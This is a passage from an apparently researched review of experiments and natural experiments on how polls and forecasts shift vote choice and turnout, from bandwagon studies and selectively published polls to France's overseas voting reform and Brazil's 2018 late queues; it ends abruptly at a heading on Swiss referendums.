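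Denmark had eight parties in parliament at the time, so a party that rose from 21% to 26% was not necessarily winning. At the next election, in 2015, the Social Democrats gained support but lost power because their partners lost seats. The Danish readers were therefore responding to a change in a party's support, whereas the American respondents saw only the level of support. A survey experiment with 23,421 Dutch voters suggests that this difference matters. Plain poll results did not change how people intended to vote, but stressing that a party had grown in the polls won it slightly more support.

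The way a newspaper presents a poll can affect voters' choices even when the figures stay the same. In *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes*, Krause and Gahn describe an experiment in which German voters saw the same polling figures with or without margins of error. In a close race, seeing the margins led more people to choose one of the two largest parties, particularly when a comment stressed that the result was open. This looks like strategic voting by people who thought their vote might help decide which large party came first. It isn't a bandwagon effect, because nobody's lead had changed.

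Experimenters have also looked for effects during real campaigns. For *Capturing the Effects of Public Opinion Polls on Voter Support* (2014), Knappen telephoned 101 registered voters in a New York congressional district in 2012 and asked how strongly they supported each candidate. Knappen then gave some of them the results of a poll with one candidate ahead by 59% to 41%, and telephoned everyone again. The results made no significant difference to their support, but with so few voters, the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one Rothschild and Malhotra found.

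### Votes with money at stake

Telling a survey company that one would vote for the leader has no consequences, so Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, let participants' votes decide how to divide $1,200 among real organisations. Farjam recruited 1,113 Americans online and had them vote on four issues: abortion and families, the environment, firearms, and immigration. Each issue had three organisations. For the environment, they were Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change. Three of the six groups of participants saw polls before voting.

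The polls gave the most popular organisation an additional 7% of the votes on average, taken from both the least popular option and the one in between. A change in turnout can't explain this, because participants who refused to vote lost their payment, and only two refused. Strategic voting does not explain it well either. Some groups voted under a majority system, where a vote for the organisation in third place is likely to be wasted, and others under full representation, where it still counts. If people had switched to avoid wasting their votes, the gain should have been larger under the majority system, but it was about the same under both. The stakes were real but low, at about a dollar per participant.

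Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues (2023), in *Can biased polls distort electoral results*, gave voters a personal financial interest in who won, and let them learn from experience. Their 375 students in England voted in groups of fifteen, in fifteen elections between candidates J and K. Each candidate had a fixed position on a left–right scale, which everyone knew, and a quality between 1 and 120, which changed from one election to the next. A voter's payoff was

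100 − 5 × (distance from the winner's position) + (the winner's quality).

Seven of the fifteen voters knew the candidates' qualities and the other eight didn't. Before each election, the experimenters ran five polls, each of four randomly chosen voters. The results could help the uninformed voters judge the candidates. If K polled well even though many of the informed voters stood closer to J, K was probably the better candidate.

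In the biased sessions, the experimenters published only the two polls that were best for K. They ran three versions of the comparison:

| Polls published in the unbiased sessions | Did voters in the biased sessions know the rule? | Gain in K's vote share | Elections won by K, unbiased and biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | No | 16 points | 60% and 80% |
| Two at random | No | 8.6 points | 62% and 73% |
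| All five | Yes | 6.1 points | 57% and 64% |

The gain in vote share was statistically significant in all three versions, but the increase in K's victories was not significant in the third. Selective publication also led to worse choices. In the first version, J lost 12 of the 60 biased elections despite being the higher-quality candidate, whereas the higher-quality candidate won every election in which voters saw all five polls.

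The third version is the most informative, because the instructions explained exactly how the experimenters would select the polls. The backlash against K that some of the researchers' colleagues had predicted didn't happen. Voters allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. K averaged 74.5% in the published polls, voters expected K to get 68.7%, and K actually got 65.5%. In the unbiased sessions, K polled at 59.7% and got 59.4% of the vote. Selective publication therefore raised the published figure by about 15 points and the vote by about 6, so k is roughly 0.4. This is unsurprisingly higher than in the American policy study, because the uninformed students had no other source of information about quality, while real voters have debates, news reports and a candidate's record.

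This kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. In a 2019 version of the study, Boukouras and colleagues counted retweets of poll results and found an average of about 24 per result. In Britain, each point that Labour gained was associated with 7.3 more retweets, and each point that the Conservatives gained with 2.5 fewer. Someone who relied on retweets would therefore have seen more polls that were good for Labour, even if every pollster had worked honestly. Users who mostly follow people on their own side would see a different selection, so the bias on Twitter is less uniform than it was in the laboratory.

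### Why people follow a poll

People may follow a poll because they are learning from others, because they want to fit in, or because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Someone who expects to live under a policy can reduce this discomfort by deciding that the policy is not so bad. Rothschild and Malhotra list all three explanations in their 2014 article without testing them, but they had compared them in a 2012 working paper. According to Snyder (2012), opinions moved by 11.3% when respondents read that many experts favoured a position, by 8.1% when the poll was of the general public, and by 6.2% when it was of "people like me".

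Malhotra and Rothschild concluded that learning was the main reason people followed the polls, and found little sign of dissonance. If people had mainly wanted to fit in, those most like them should have had the most influence. The order of the three figures only weakly supports the conclusion. If all three are about as precise as the 8.1 in the published article, the gap between 11.3 and 6.2 could be due to chance. People may also follow experts for their knowledge and the general public for some other reason.

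Another result from the same project strengthens the case that people learn from polls. In the version with probabilities, some respondents saw a policy's chance of passing instead of its level of support, and this had no effect on their attitudes. People who wanted to be on the winning side, or to make their peace with a coming defeat, should have cared most about the chance of passing. But respondents could learn less from it about how many people had considered the policy and liked it.

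Lammers and colleagues studied the same question by following 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election. A month before the vote, 64% intended to support one of the two leading parties. Of these, 14.4% ended up voting for a smaller party, while 22.1% of the smaller parties' supporters switched to a leading one. Because the smaller parties had fewer supporters to begin with, the leading parties still lost slightly more voters than they gained.

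Voters who scored higher in a quiz on Polish politics were less likely to switch to a leading party, with about 40% lower odds for each standard deviation. Firmer preferences alone wouldn't explain this, because these voters were no less likely to leave a leading party. People who cared more about equality were more likely to leave one, with about 55% higher odds for each standard deviation. Voters' need to belong predicted neither kind of switch. However, Lammers and colleagues counted every switch, whether or not a poll had prompted it, so some of these voters may have been reacting to the campaign.

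To test for causes, the researchers ran simulated elections for an organisation's board, first with 202 Americans and then with 200 Europeans. Participants picked a candidate and read that either 90% or 10% of the other voters supported that candidate. Some then read that they had forgotten a little about the election, and others that they had come to think it fair to include both candidates in important decisions. Among Americans whose candidate was behind, the forgetful group rated their likelihood of switching at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 in the fairness group. Among those whose candidate was ahead, the forgetful group gave the lower rating, 2.4 compared with 3.6. The European results showed the same pattern but were weaker.

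These experiments fit the idea that bandwagon and underdog effects have separate causes, but don't prove it. No group read a neutral text, so the results could mean either that forgetting encouraged people to join the leader or that a concern for fairness held them back. The text about fairness also came close to telling participants what to answer.

Learning is a harder explanation to apply to the informed students in the biased-poll experiments. They already knew which candidate would earn them more, so the polls gave them no useful information. Yet when voters did not know about the selection, informed voters chose K against their own financial interest in 8.6% of their decisions with all five polls and 19.8% with the two best for K. Boukouras and colleagues think these students may have liked voting for the likely winner. When voters knew about the selection, the proportion hardly changed,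 at 8.8% and 9.1%. At least in the laboratory, then, some people seem to support a candidate because that candidate is leading, but only when they trust the poll.

### How far the results carry to an election

Random assignment leaves little doubt that the polls caused the differences in these experiments, but the differences might not last until election day. Rothschild and Malhotra asked participants for their opinions again immediately after showing them the figure. Dahlgaard and colleagues measured voting intentions in the same survey that presented the article, and could not check how anyone later voted. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, which Dahlgaard and colleagues tried to limit by asking about every party.

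Other differences from a real campaign could make the estimates too high or too low. Experimenters make sure that people look at a poll, while many voters never see one, so the effect on a whole electorate should be smaller. But voters who follow the news see dozens of polls, and small effects might add up. Party loyalty probably weakens the effect in general elections. Rothschild and Malhotra expect stronger effects in primaries, where voters can't use the party label to choose. In most of these experiments, the trailing side had no chance to respond to a bad poll with more advertising or a change of message.

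Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021), in *The Power of Polls*, used a setting closer to a campaign. They ran ten experiments in Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, in which participants took part in a simulated election campaign and were randomly assigned to have access to polls or not. The researchers measured both the final vote and how much information participants looked for. The second measure helps because a poll could change a vote indirectly, for example by persuading someone that a candidate is not worth reading about, and a survey that shows one figure and then asks for an opinion cannot detect this.

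Even if k is small, a poll could occasionally decide an election. Krause and Gahn point out that more than a quarter of parliamentary elections in the European Union since 2000 have had margins of less than 2.5 points. If k is 0.14 and a poll overstates one of two parties by five points, that party gains about 0.7 points and its margin improves by 1.4. This would change the winner only in the closest of those elections, and only if nearly everyone saw the poll, believed it and saw no more accurate one before voting.

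## Experiments on whether forecasts change who votes

Forecasts can also change a result through turnout, by making the race look closer or more settled. The format may matter, since the same lead looks safer when given as a chance of winning than as a share of the vote. Westwood and colleagues studied the format's effect in a survey experiment, and its effect on turnout in a game played for money.

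### Shares and chances

In the survey, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read a forecast for an invented Senate race. Candidate A shared the reader's views and candidate B did not. Some people read A's expected share of the vote, which varied from 45% to 55%. Others read A's chance of winning, which varied from 13% to 87%, and a third group read both. Everyone then estimated A's share and A's chance. The researchers treated 55% of the vote and an 87% chance as the same forecast, but readers took them very differently:

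| Forecast that people read | Share of the vote they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning were also about 7% more certain of who would win. Some mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Among those who read only a chance of winning, 8.6% estimated candidate A's vote share to be within one percentage point of that chance. Overall, 38% of participants gave the same figure for A's vote share and chance of winning, although 17% answered 50% to both, a sensible answer for a tied race.

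The two forecasts in the table were not quite equivalent. Half of the people who read a vote share but no chance of winning also read a margin of error of 2 points, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. A candidate on 55% would be five standard errors above a tie and almost certain to win. For the same candidate, an 87% chance of winning implies a standard error of about 4.4 points. This mismatch makes the result more striking, because the people who read only the share were less confident despite having reason to be more so. Adding the margin of error did not change people's answers.

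Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, objected that people shown a candidate's chance of winning were underconfident, which seems to contradict the idea that such forecasts make people too sure of the result. Silver is right about the numbers, since people told that A had an 87% chance of winning put it at only 70%. But people shown A's forecast vote share were further off, at about 60%. Showing chances instead of shares therefore gave people a better idea of who would win but a worse idea of the margin. This could lower turnout by misleading people into expecting a landslide or by helping them realise that the favourite will probably win, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

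Oleg Urminsky, who had compared the same two formats in work with Lucy Shen, agreed that showing people a candidate's chance of winning makes them expect a bigger win, but doubted that this matters much for elections. He argued that the two formats leave people with similar beliefs about a close race, and that although beliefs differ more when a race is lopsided, a great many people would then have to stay at home to change the winner. This is a good argument if the forecast is right. But if forecasters wrongly describe a close race as lopsided, people can greatly overestimate the lead in a race that a small change in turnout could decide. In one of Urminsky and Shen's own studies, people who read Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast share was 52.6%.

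Urminsky and Shen pooled four studies with 854 participants and also found no significant effect of forecasts on whether people intended to vote. Intentions are a weak test, however. About 93% of Westwood and colleagues' respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they had read, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### A vote that costs a dollar

Westwood and colleagues ran a game in which 1,171 people played five rounds of an election between two teams. Players started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They won $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected share of the vote and its chance of winning, supposedly calculated from a poll of the players. The researchers had drawn both figures at random, ensuring only that both showed the same team ahead.

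Players voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. The voting rate fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The effect was about the same for the leading team as for the trailing one. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

The evidence that people ignore vote shares is weaker than it appears. Turnout fell by an estimated 0.17 points for each point that a candidate's chance of winning moved away from 50%, and by 0.13 points for each point that the vote share did. The second estimate is much less precise because the share never moved more than ten points from 50%. After the researchers adjusted for how much each figure varied, the chance of winning had a significantly larger effect. But players always saw both figures together, so the results show which one they preferred to use. People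 who see only a vote share might pay more attention to it.

The players were not calculating the value of a vote. Voting cost $1 and winning instead of losing was worth $4, so voting was worth the money only if a vote had more than a one in four chance of deciding the result. In practice, a vote in a large group can't have that high a chance, yet in a further experiment, players responded to the forecast the same way whether they were told their group had about 32 members or about 512. They seem to have had only a rough sense of whether voting was worthwhile, and a high or low chance of winning made it seem less so.

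Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Clinton in 2016. The game showed no difference between leaders and trailers, so Democrats would need to have seen more forecasts or believed them more. Every website they examined that published chances of winning had a left-leaning audience. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, more than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably, a higher share than in other recent elections. Between 1952 and 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, even after the researchers allowed for past turnout, party and the actual margin.

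As a rough calculation, if three in ten Democrats were 2.5% less likely to vote, Clinton would lose around 1% of the Democratic vote, or half a point of the total. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so even this effect would probably have changed the result only in Michigan. The calculation also attributes all of the Democrats' confidence to forecasts, although ordinary polls showed Clinton ahead too. Some Republicans also expected an easy win and may have stayed at home.

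### Four ways to draw a forecast

Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public*, studied forecasts during a real campaign, the US midterm elections of 2022. They built their own model of the elections for state governor and published its forecasts on a website, which they updated every weekday in the last weeks of the campaign. They recruited 1,327 people in 15 states, of whom 1,020 looked at their own state's forecast before the election and 884 returned after it. Each person saw one of four displays:

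- a single plot of 100 dots, each standing for one possible result
- two such plots, one for each candidate
- two shaded bars showing the range of each candidate's likely vote
- an animation in which balls bounced down a board of pegs, as in a game show, and piled up at the possible results.

Participants rated their emotions, their trust in the forecast and their intention to vote on seven-point scales. After people saw a forecast that favoured a Democrat, their positive emotions were 0.35 points higher than in the first survey and their negative emotions 0.30 points lower. Trust in the forecast's accuracy and fairness rose by 0.50 points, or by 0.82 when the forecast favoured a Republican. Trust rose again after the election in the 14 states where the forecast had predicted the winner.

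How strongly people intended to vote depended on which forecast display they saw. The largest difference Yang and colleagues describe was 0.78 points, with the shaded bars producing a stronger intention than the single dot plot, possibly because two overlapping bars make a race look closer. People who saw the bars were more likely to write that close races make votes count. But everyone who rated their intention had already seen a forecast, so the study can't show whether forecasts raise or lower turnout compared with having no forecast.

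Participants disagreed about whether seeing their candidate ahead or behind encourages voting. In 9% of the comments made before the election, they said that seeing one's candidate ahead discourages voting, and in 7% that it encourages it. For a candidate who was behind, the figures were 6% for discourages and 9% for encourages. In another 29%, participants said that they would vote regardless or would decide on other grounds. The sample was also unusually committed to voting, as 77% reported having voted, compared with 46% turnout among the general public.

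The model predicted the wrong winner in Nevada. Yang and colleagues estimated how Nevadans would have answered after a correct forecast and compared this with their actual answers. The wrong forecast lowered positive emotions by 0.54 points but trust by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Intentions to vote in future may have risen slightly, though the estimate of 0.19 points is compatible with no change. Because there was one wrong forecast in one state, the effect of the error is hard to separate from the effect of that particular result.

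### Elections in the laboratory

Laboratory elections can show how turnout responds to a forecast when nothing else changes. Participants belong to one of two groups and cannot switch. They earn more if their group wins, and pay a small sum to vote. The decisive-vote model predicts higher turnout in close races, and a higher turnout rate in the smaller group than in the larger one.

Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, found that turnout was higher when the groups were close in size, lower when the electorate was larger, and higher among supporters of the less popular side. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter version and also found that close races and being in the smaller group raised turnout. In the original experiment, though, the smaller group voted at only a slightly higher rate.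 With nine voters, its turnout was 44% or 48%, depending on how lopsided the groups were, compared with 40% or 45% for the larger group.

John Duffy and Margit Tavits asked students in ten-person elections how likely their vote was to be decisive. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports that students who gave a higher chance voted more often, but that they greatly overestimated it. The finding supports a link between beliefs and turnout, but not the idea that voters estimate that chance accurately.

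In *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, Großer and Schram (2008) compared elections with and without polls. They divided 288 students in Amsterdam into electorates of twelve, and each electorate held about 100 elections between two groups. The groups' sizes varied between elections, from six against six to nine against three. Voting cost one token. Every member of the winning group received four tokens, and every member of the losing group received one. In half of the electorates, students saw a perfectly accurate poll of the groups' sizes before each vote.

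The polls raised turnout by 22% to 28%, or roughly ten percentage points in most of the experiment. The increase came entirely from floating voters, whose group could change between elections. Without polls, about 30% of them voted, compared with about 40% of the voters who always stayed in the same group. With polls, floating voters voted at about the same rate as the others. They had at least as much to gain from winning, so the uncertainty itself seems to have kept them from voting.

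Polls had the strongest effect when they showed a tie. Turnout then reached 49% in the electorates with only floating voters and 58% in the mixed ones. This high turnout was wasteful, because with six people on each side the electorate earned 30 tokens in total whoever won, and each vote cost a token. A vote can be worth more to the group when the sides are unequal. With seven against five, the electorate earned 33 tokens if the larger group won and 27 if the smaller one did. Polls made a majority of seven more likely to win, so they tended to help majorities and either did little for minorities or harmed them. On average, the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

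In Großer and Schram's elections, the larger group voted at a higher rate than the smaller one, the reverse of what Levine and Palfrey found. *On public opinion polls and voters' turnout* also describes an experiment in which polls in close races raised turnout more on the slightly larger side than on the smaller one. Großer and Schram suggest two reasons for the conflicting results. Voters in Levine and Palfrey's experiment each had a different, private cost of voting. They also faced the same split between the two sides for fifty elections in a row, so they had time, as real voters rarely do, to learn that a vote from the larger side was less likely to matter.

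In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017) asked participants what result they expected before they decided whether to vote. Twenty-two groups of nine people each held twenty elections between red and blue. Before each election, a computer chose a red or a blue jar at random. Two-thirds of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. Each person's preferred colour was the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen jar. Some groups learned nothing more, some learned which jar the computer had chosen, and some held a poll among themselves.

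Turnout was higher in elections that people expected to be close than in lopsided ones, when expected wins and expected losses were counted together. But when the two were separated, people were more likely to vote the further ahead they expected their own colour to be, and many voted even when they expected a landslide in their favour. A desire to change the result can't explain this. Agranov and colleagues found that a model in which people enjoy voting for the winner fitted much of the behaviour.

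Informing participants about the electorate led to more landslides, whereas the decisive-vote model predicts closer races. The information did not lower participants' total earnings. The groups' own polls badly overstated turnout. About 82% of participants said they would vote, but only 42% of those did.

### Telling real voters that a race is close

Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler tested the model outside the laboratory after an election for a seat in the Massachusetts state legislature ended in an exact tie and had to be rerun. Before the second election, they telephoned a random selection of voters to tell them about the tie and say that the new race was likely to be close. Gerber and colleagues report that the calls had no effect on turnout, except perhaps among people who usually voted anyway. The researchers reached only 936 people, so they could have missed an effect of a few percentage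 points.

Gerber carried out two much larger experiments with Hoffman, Morgan and Raymond. The first took place before the 2010 elections for governor in 13 states. About 6,700 people took an online survey that showed them a real recent poll for their state. Half saw the closest poll the researchers could find, and half saw the most lopsided, with the same candidate ahead in both. The average lead was 2.3 points in the close polls and 16.3 in the others. The researchers then used official records to check who had voted.

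Before seeing a poll, participants greatly overestimated the chance of a very close race. The median participant put the chance of a margin under 100 votes at 10%, but only one of 835 contested elections for governor since 1950 had been that close. Participants who read a close poll expected a margin 2.8 points smaller than those who read a lopsided one, and raised their estimate of the chance of a margin under 100 votes by about 2.5 points more. Yet 71.9% of them voted, compared with 72.1% of those who read a lopsided poll.

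In 2014, researchers sent postcards showing either a close or a lopsided poll to about 125,000 people in seven states. Turnout was 53.8% among those who received a close poll and 53.5% among those who received a lopsided one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 0.8 percentage points. Some postcards also carried an expert's prediction that few people would vote, which should make each vote count for more, but this had no significant effect on turnout either.

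The average leads on the two kinds of postcard were 0.3 and 7.7 points. If the standard error of the vote share is 2 points, the leader's chances of winning are about 53% and 97%. A difference of that size lowered turnout by roughly 7 points in Westwood and colleagues' game, nearly ten times the largest drop consistent with the postcard experiment. Either the game greatly exaggerates what happens in an election, or people don't convert a lead in vote share into a chance of winning. Neither of Gerber and colleagues' experiments told people a candidate's chance of winning, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

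### Did everyone end up with the same information?

*Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023), a study of Swiss referendums, found that closer polls do raise turnout. It offers another explanation for these null results. Voters who had read an unrepresentative poll could also follow the news, as could those in the comparison groups, so by election day both may have believed the same thing about the race. If so, the experiments did not test whether that belief affects turnout.

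To rule out the influence of later news, Gerber and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote immediately after showing them the poll, and again found no difference. Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar had found the same in 1994 with about 400 voters. But stated intentions are a poor guide to turnout, as the laboratory polls show, and many people may have given a high figure regardless of what they had just read.

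The timing also makes complete convergence unlikely. Gerber and colleagues emailed the 2010 participants a reminder of their poll on the Friday before the vote, and 3,900 people opened it, some on the Monday or on election day. Most of the 2014 postcards arrived about a week before the election. The news would have had to erase the effect of the polls within days to be the full explanation.

A more serious problem is that the experiments changed beliefs so little. In 2010, a 14-point difference between the polls moved people's expected margin by only 2.8 points, a fifth as much. Nobody measured beliefs in 2014, but if the postcards worked equally well, their 7.4-point difference moved the expected margin by about 1.5 points. Across the states in the 2010 experiment, turnout was 2.6 points higher for every 10 points closer the actual race was. Even if voters' beliefs caused that whole relationship,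 a change of 1.5 points would raise turnout by only 0.4 points, which is well within the limit of 0.8 and close to the 0.3 that the researchers observed.

Gerber and colleagues calculate from the two experiments together that perceived closeness accounts for at most 13% of the relationship between actual closeness and turnout. They suspect that parties' efforts to get people to vote explain more of it. But any estimate that uses the postcards depends on how much the postcards changed beliefs. The experiments are good evidence that adding one more poll to an ordinary campaign hardly affects turnout, but weaker evidence about the effect of a forecast that changes what most voters expect.

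How people receive the information may also matter. Westwood and colleagues cite experiments by Daniel Biggers and others in which news of a close poll raised turnout when delivered by telephone but not by postcard. One possible reason is that some people didn't read the postcard. This can't explain the 2010 result, because those participants read the poll on a screen and then answered questions about it.

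Agranov and colleagues also point out that Gerber and colleagues' American experiments did not account for which candidate each voter favoured. If people turn out more when their own side is ahead, a poll showing a closer race should discourage the leader's supporters and encourage the other side's. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Kate Orkin's field experiment in South Africa and Agranov and colleagues' laboratory elections as evidence of such a bandwagon effect in turnout.

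Such reactions could cancel out in the overall turnout rate and still decide the election. If two candidates have equal support, and a poll raises turnout from 72% to 73% among one candidate's supporters and lowers it to 71% among the other's, overall turnout is unchanged but the first candidate wins by 1.4 points.

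## Real elections in which some voters knew more than others

Some real elections let researchers study stronger information than an experimenter could send. A postcard about one poll barely changes what a voter expects, but before 2005, many French citizens in the Caribbean and the Pacific could hear who had won a presidential election and then vote in it the same day.

### Voting after the winner is known

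Until 2005 the whole of France voted on the same Sunday. At 8 p.m. in Paris, television channels announced estimates of the result from exit polls and early counts. In the 1981 presidential runoff, the main public channel gave the winner 51.7%, and the official figure was 51.76%. The news reached Martinique, French Guiana and other territories on or near the American continent by about 2 p.m. local time, and French Polynesia by 9 a.m. Voters in these western territories made up about 1.5% of the electorate, so they could almost never change the outcome. The government worried that the news was keeping them at home and influencing their choices. From 2005 they voted on the Saturday, before anyone on the mainland.

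In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Morton, Muller and colleagues used this reform to estimate how knowing the result affected turnout. They compared the five western territories with four eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, where people had always voted before the mainland's results came out.

| Average turnout | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories (could know the result in 2002 but not in 2007) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
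| Eastern territories (could not know it in either year) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

Turnout rose everywhere in 2007, so the reform can't explain all of the 19-point rise in the west. The 9-point rise in the eastern territories is a rough estimate of how much western turnout would have risen without the reform. Subtracting it leaves an estimated effect of 10 points, or about 11 with unrounded figures. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in turnout, so permanent differences between east and west, such as distance to the polling station, don't affect the estimate.

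The method assumes that turnout in the two groups would have changed equally without the reform. The trends were roughly parallel between 1981 and 2002, and the researchers found no effect when they ran the analysis as if the reform had happened in 1994. When they used all the presidential elections from 1981 to 2012 and added mainland France to the comparison, the estimate ranged from 6 to 18 points, depending on how they adjusted for trends and population.

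A weakness is that 2002 was an unusual election. The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the final round, and most people in the overseas territories are not white. Without the first round of 2002, the simplest estimate falls to 9 points, with a standard error of 5, which is only weakly significant.

The reform also moved the vote to Saturday, which people may find more convenient. Parliamentary elections moved too, but mainland results don't decide who becomes a territory's member of parliament, so if Saturday voting explained the rise, turnout should have risen in these elections as well. Comparing 2002 with 2007 gives an increase of 4 points with a standard error of 5, which is too imprecise to show whether it did. The elections from 1997 to 2012 give increases of only 1 to 3 points with a standard error of 3, which makes an effect of 11 points unlikely. Saturday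 voting may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. Candidates may also have campaigned harder in the territories once these voted first, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of voters' knowledge.

On these figures, about 57% of people in the western territories would have voted in 2002 if they had not known the result, but 46% did. The news therefore kept home roughly one in five people who would otherwise have voted. The effect on people who actually knew the result was probably larger, because some people in the Caribbean had voted in the morning, before there was any news.

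Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect. For each ballot, they compared the national winner's lead over the runner-up in the western territories with that candidate's lead in the rest of France. Before 2005, each extra point of lead in the rest of France went with a lead 1.18 points larger in the western territories. Afterwards, it went with a lead 4.04 points smaller. The researchers interpret the difference of 5.22 as a sign that voters had followed the mainland when they knew its choice. They can't tell whether people switched candidates or the loser's supporters stayed at home.

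This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on turnout. Voters who don't know the mainland's choice have no reason to vote strongly against it, so something else must explain a slope of −4. The slope comes from only four ballots, two in 2007 and two in 2012. Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, led by 5 to 6 points in 2007, and François Hollande, on the left, led by 1 to 3 points in 2012. If the territories liked Hollande better than Sarkozy, the slope would be negative whatever voters knew.

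Americans have argued about the same problem since the 1960s, because voting on the West Coast ends hours after it ends in the east. In 1980 NBC declared Ronald Reagan president at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, and Jimmy Carter conceded before voting in the west had ended. Newspapers described people leaving the queues outside polling places. Studies of the 1964 election had found hardly any effect, and studies of 1980 disagreed. John Jackson found in 1983 that the coverage had reduced turnout, but later reviewers criticised the survey data as unreliable. Any effect should also be smaller than in France, where the presidential ballot has no other contest on it. American ballots include other contests, which give people a reason to vote even when they know who the next president will be.

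*About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog, notes that people blamed poor Democratic turnout on expected defeat in 1980 and, more recently, on expected victory. The decisive-vote model allows both explanations, but it doesn't explain why only Democrats would stay at home. The post suggests that most people doing these analyses are Democrats, who implicitly treat Republicans' behaviour as fixed.

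### Voting while the count comes in

In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, some people learned the partial result while queuing to vote. Officials had introduced fingerprint readers to identify voters, but these often failed and caused delays. Brazil releases no counts until polls close in its westernmost time zone, at 7 p.m. Brasília time. Most polling stations have closed by then, but anyone who joined the queue before closing time may still vote. The first figures from round one showed the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro with 49%, Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party with 26% and Ciro Gomes with 12.5%.

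Araújo and Gatto, in *Casting ballots when knowing results*, obtained the time of the last vote on each of about 454,000 voting machines. They counted a machine as exposed if its last vote came after 7 p.m. This was true of 8,548 machines in round one, just under 2%. Officials then fixed many of the faults, and only about 1,080 machines, or 0.24%, were exposed in round two. Comparing exposed machines with the rest, and allowing for delay, turnout and the age, sex and schooling of the voters, they estimated these changes:

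| Candidate | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro | +5.69 points | +11.76 points |
| Haddad | −7.41 points | −12.14 points |
| Gomes | −1.97 points | did not stand |

Strategic voting could explain part of the first-round result. A Gomes supporter who mainly wanted to keep Haddad out had a reason to switch to Bolsonaro after learning that Gomes was far behind. The second round had only two candidates, so strategic voting can't explain any gain Bolsonaro made there among people who knew the count. The researchers conclude that voters were switching to the winner. Blank and spoiled votes hardly changed, so Haddad's supporters don't seem to have expressed their disappointment by casting them.

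Waiting for hours might itself turn people against established parties, and so towards Bolsonaro, who campaigned against the political system. Araújo and Gatto checked this with a placebo test, looking for the same effect at machines that closed late but before any counts came out. At those machines, Bolsonaro did 2.8 points worse than expected in round one and 1.1 points worse in round two. They also found that places with exposed machines had been more favourable to the Workers' Party in 2014 than comparable places.

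These checks make a simple dislike of queues an unlikely explanation, but the placebo group is a poor match for the exposed machines. It contained 79% of all machines in round one, when the average delay across the country was 17 minutes, so most people who voted on them must have waited far less time than those still queuing at 7 p.m.

The estimate also depends on how the model treats delay. Bolsonaro did worse where machines closed later, and the model assumes that his share falls at a constant rate of 0.065 points per minute of delay, or nearly 8 points over two hours. His share at exposed machines was 5.69 points higher than this assumption predicts. If the decline actually levels off after the first hour, some of that difference would appear even if nobody in the queue had looked at a phone.

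The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Each figure is an average over everyone who used a machine, but only the last voters could have seen the count. If a quarter of all the machine's voters voted after 7 p.m., Bolsonaro's gain among those late voters would have to be about 23 points in round one and 47 in round two.

The second-round figure has a more serious problem. Polls in the state of Acre close at 7 p.m. Brasília time, so a machine there counts as exposed if it ran even a minute late. When Araújo and Gatto exclude Acre, Bolsonaro's first-round gain is 6.4 points, close to the original estimate. His second-round gain rises to 49.9 points and its standard error grows tenfold, which suggests that only a dozen or so exposed machines were outside Acre. The same calculation implies that knowing the count cut spoiled votes by 17.8 points, although they averaged only 7.3% nationally.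 The main second-round estimate of 11.76 points is therefore largely a comparison of Acre, which voted heavily for Bolsonaro, with the rest of Brazil. On most of the exposed machines, very few people can have voted after the counts appeared.

The case against strategic voting as the explanation is therefore weaker than it first seemed from the two-round design. The first round still provides some evidence against it, because Haddad lost more than Gomes did, and a voter who wanted to stop Bolsonaro had no tactical reason to abandon the candidate in second place. Most likely, some people did switch to the leader, but far fewer than the estimates imply. Even the largest gain that Araújo and Gatto calculate for round one is about 110,000 votes, in an electorate of 147 million.

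In California, county officials assign people in thinly populated precincts to vote by mail, so some of them vote before late news reaches them. Kousser (2007) calls this a natural experiment quite close to random assignment, because these voters resemble their neighbours. Marc Meredith and Neil Malhotra used it to study the state's 2008 presidential primary. Candidates who had withdrawn before election day did better in the mail-only precincts, presumably because people had voted before they heard. Barack Obama did worse there, which Morton and colleagues take as a hint of bandwagon voting. But Hillary Clinton won the state, so late voters who chose Obama were not joining the winner. According to The Journalist's Resource, people who vote early cannot respond to any later news, including news that has nothing to do with who is ahead.

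### Close polls in Swiss referendums

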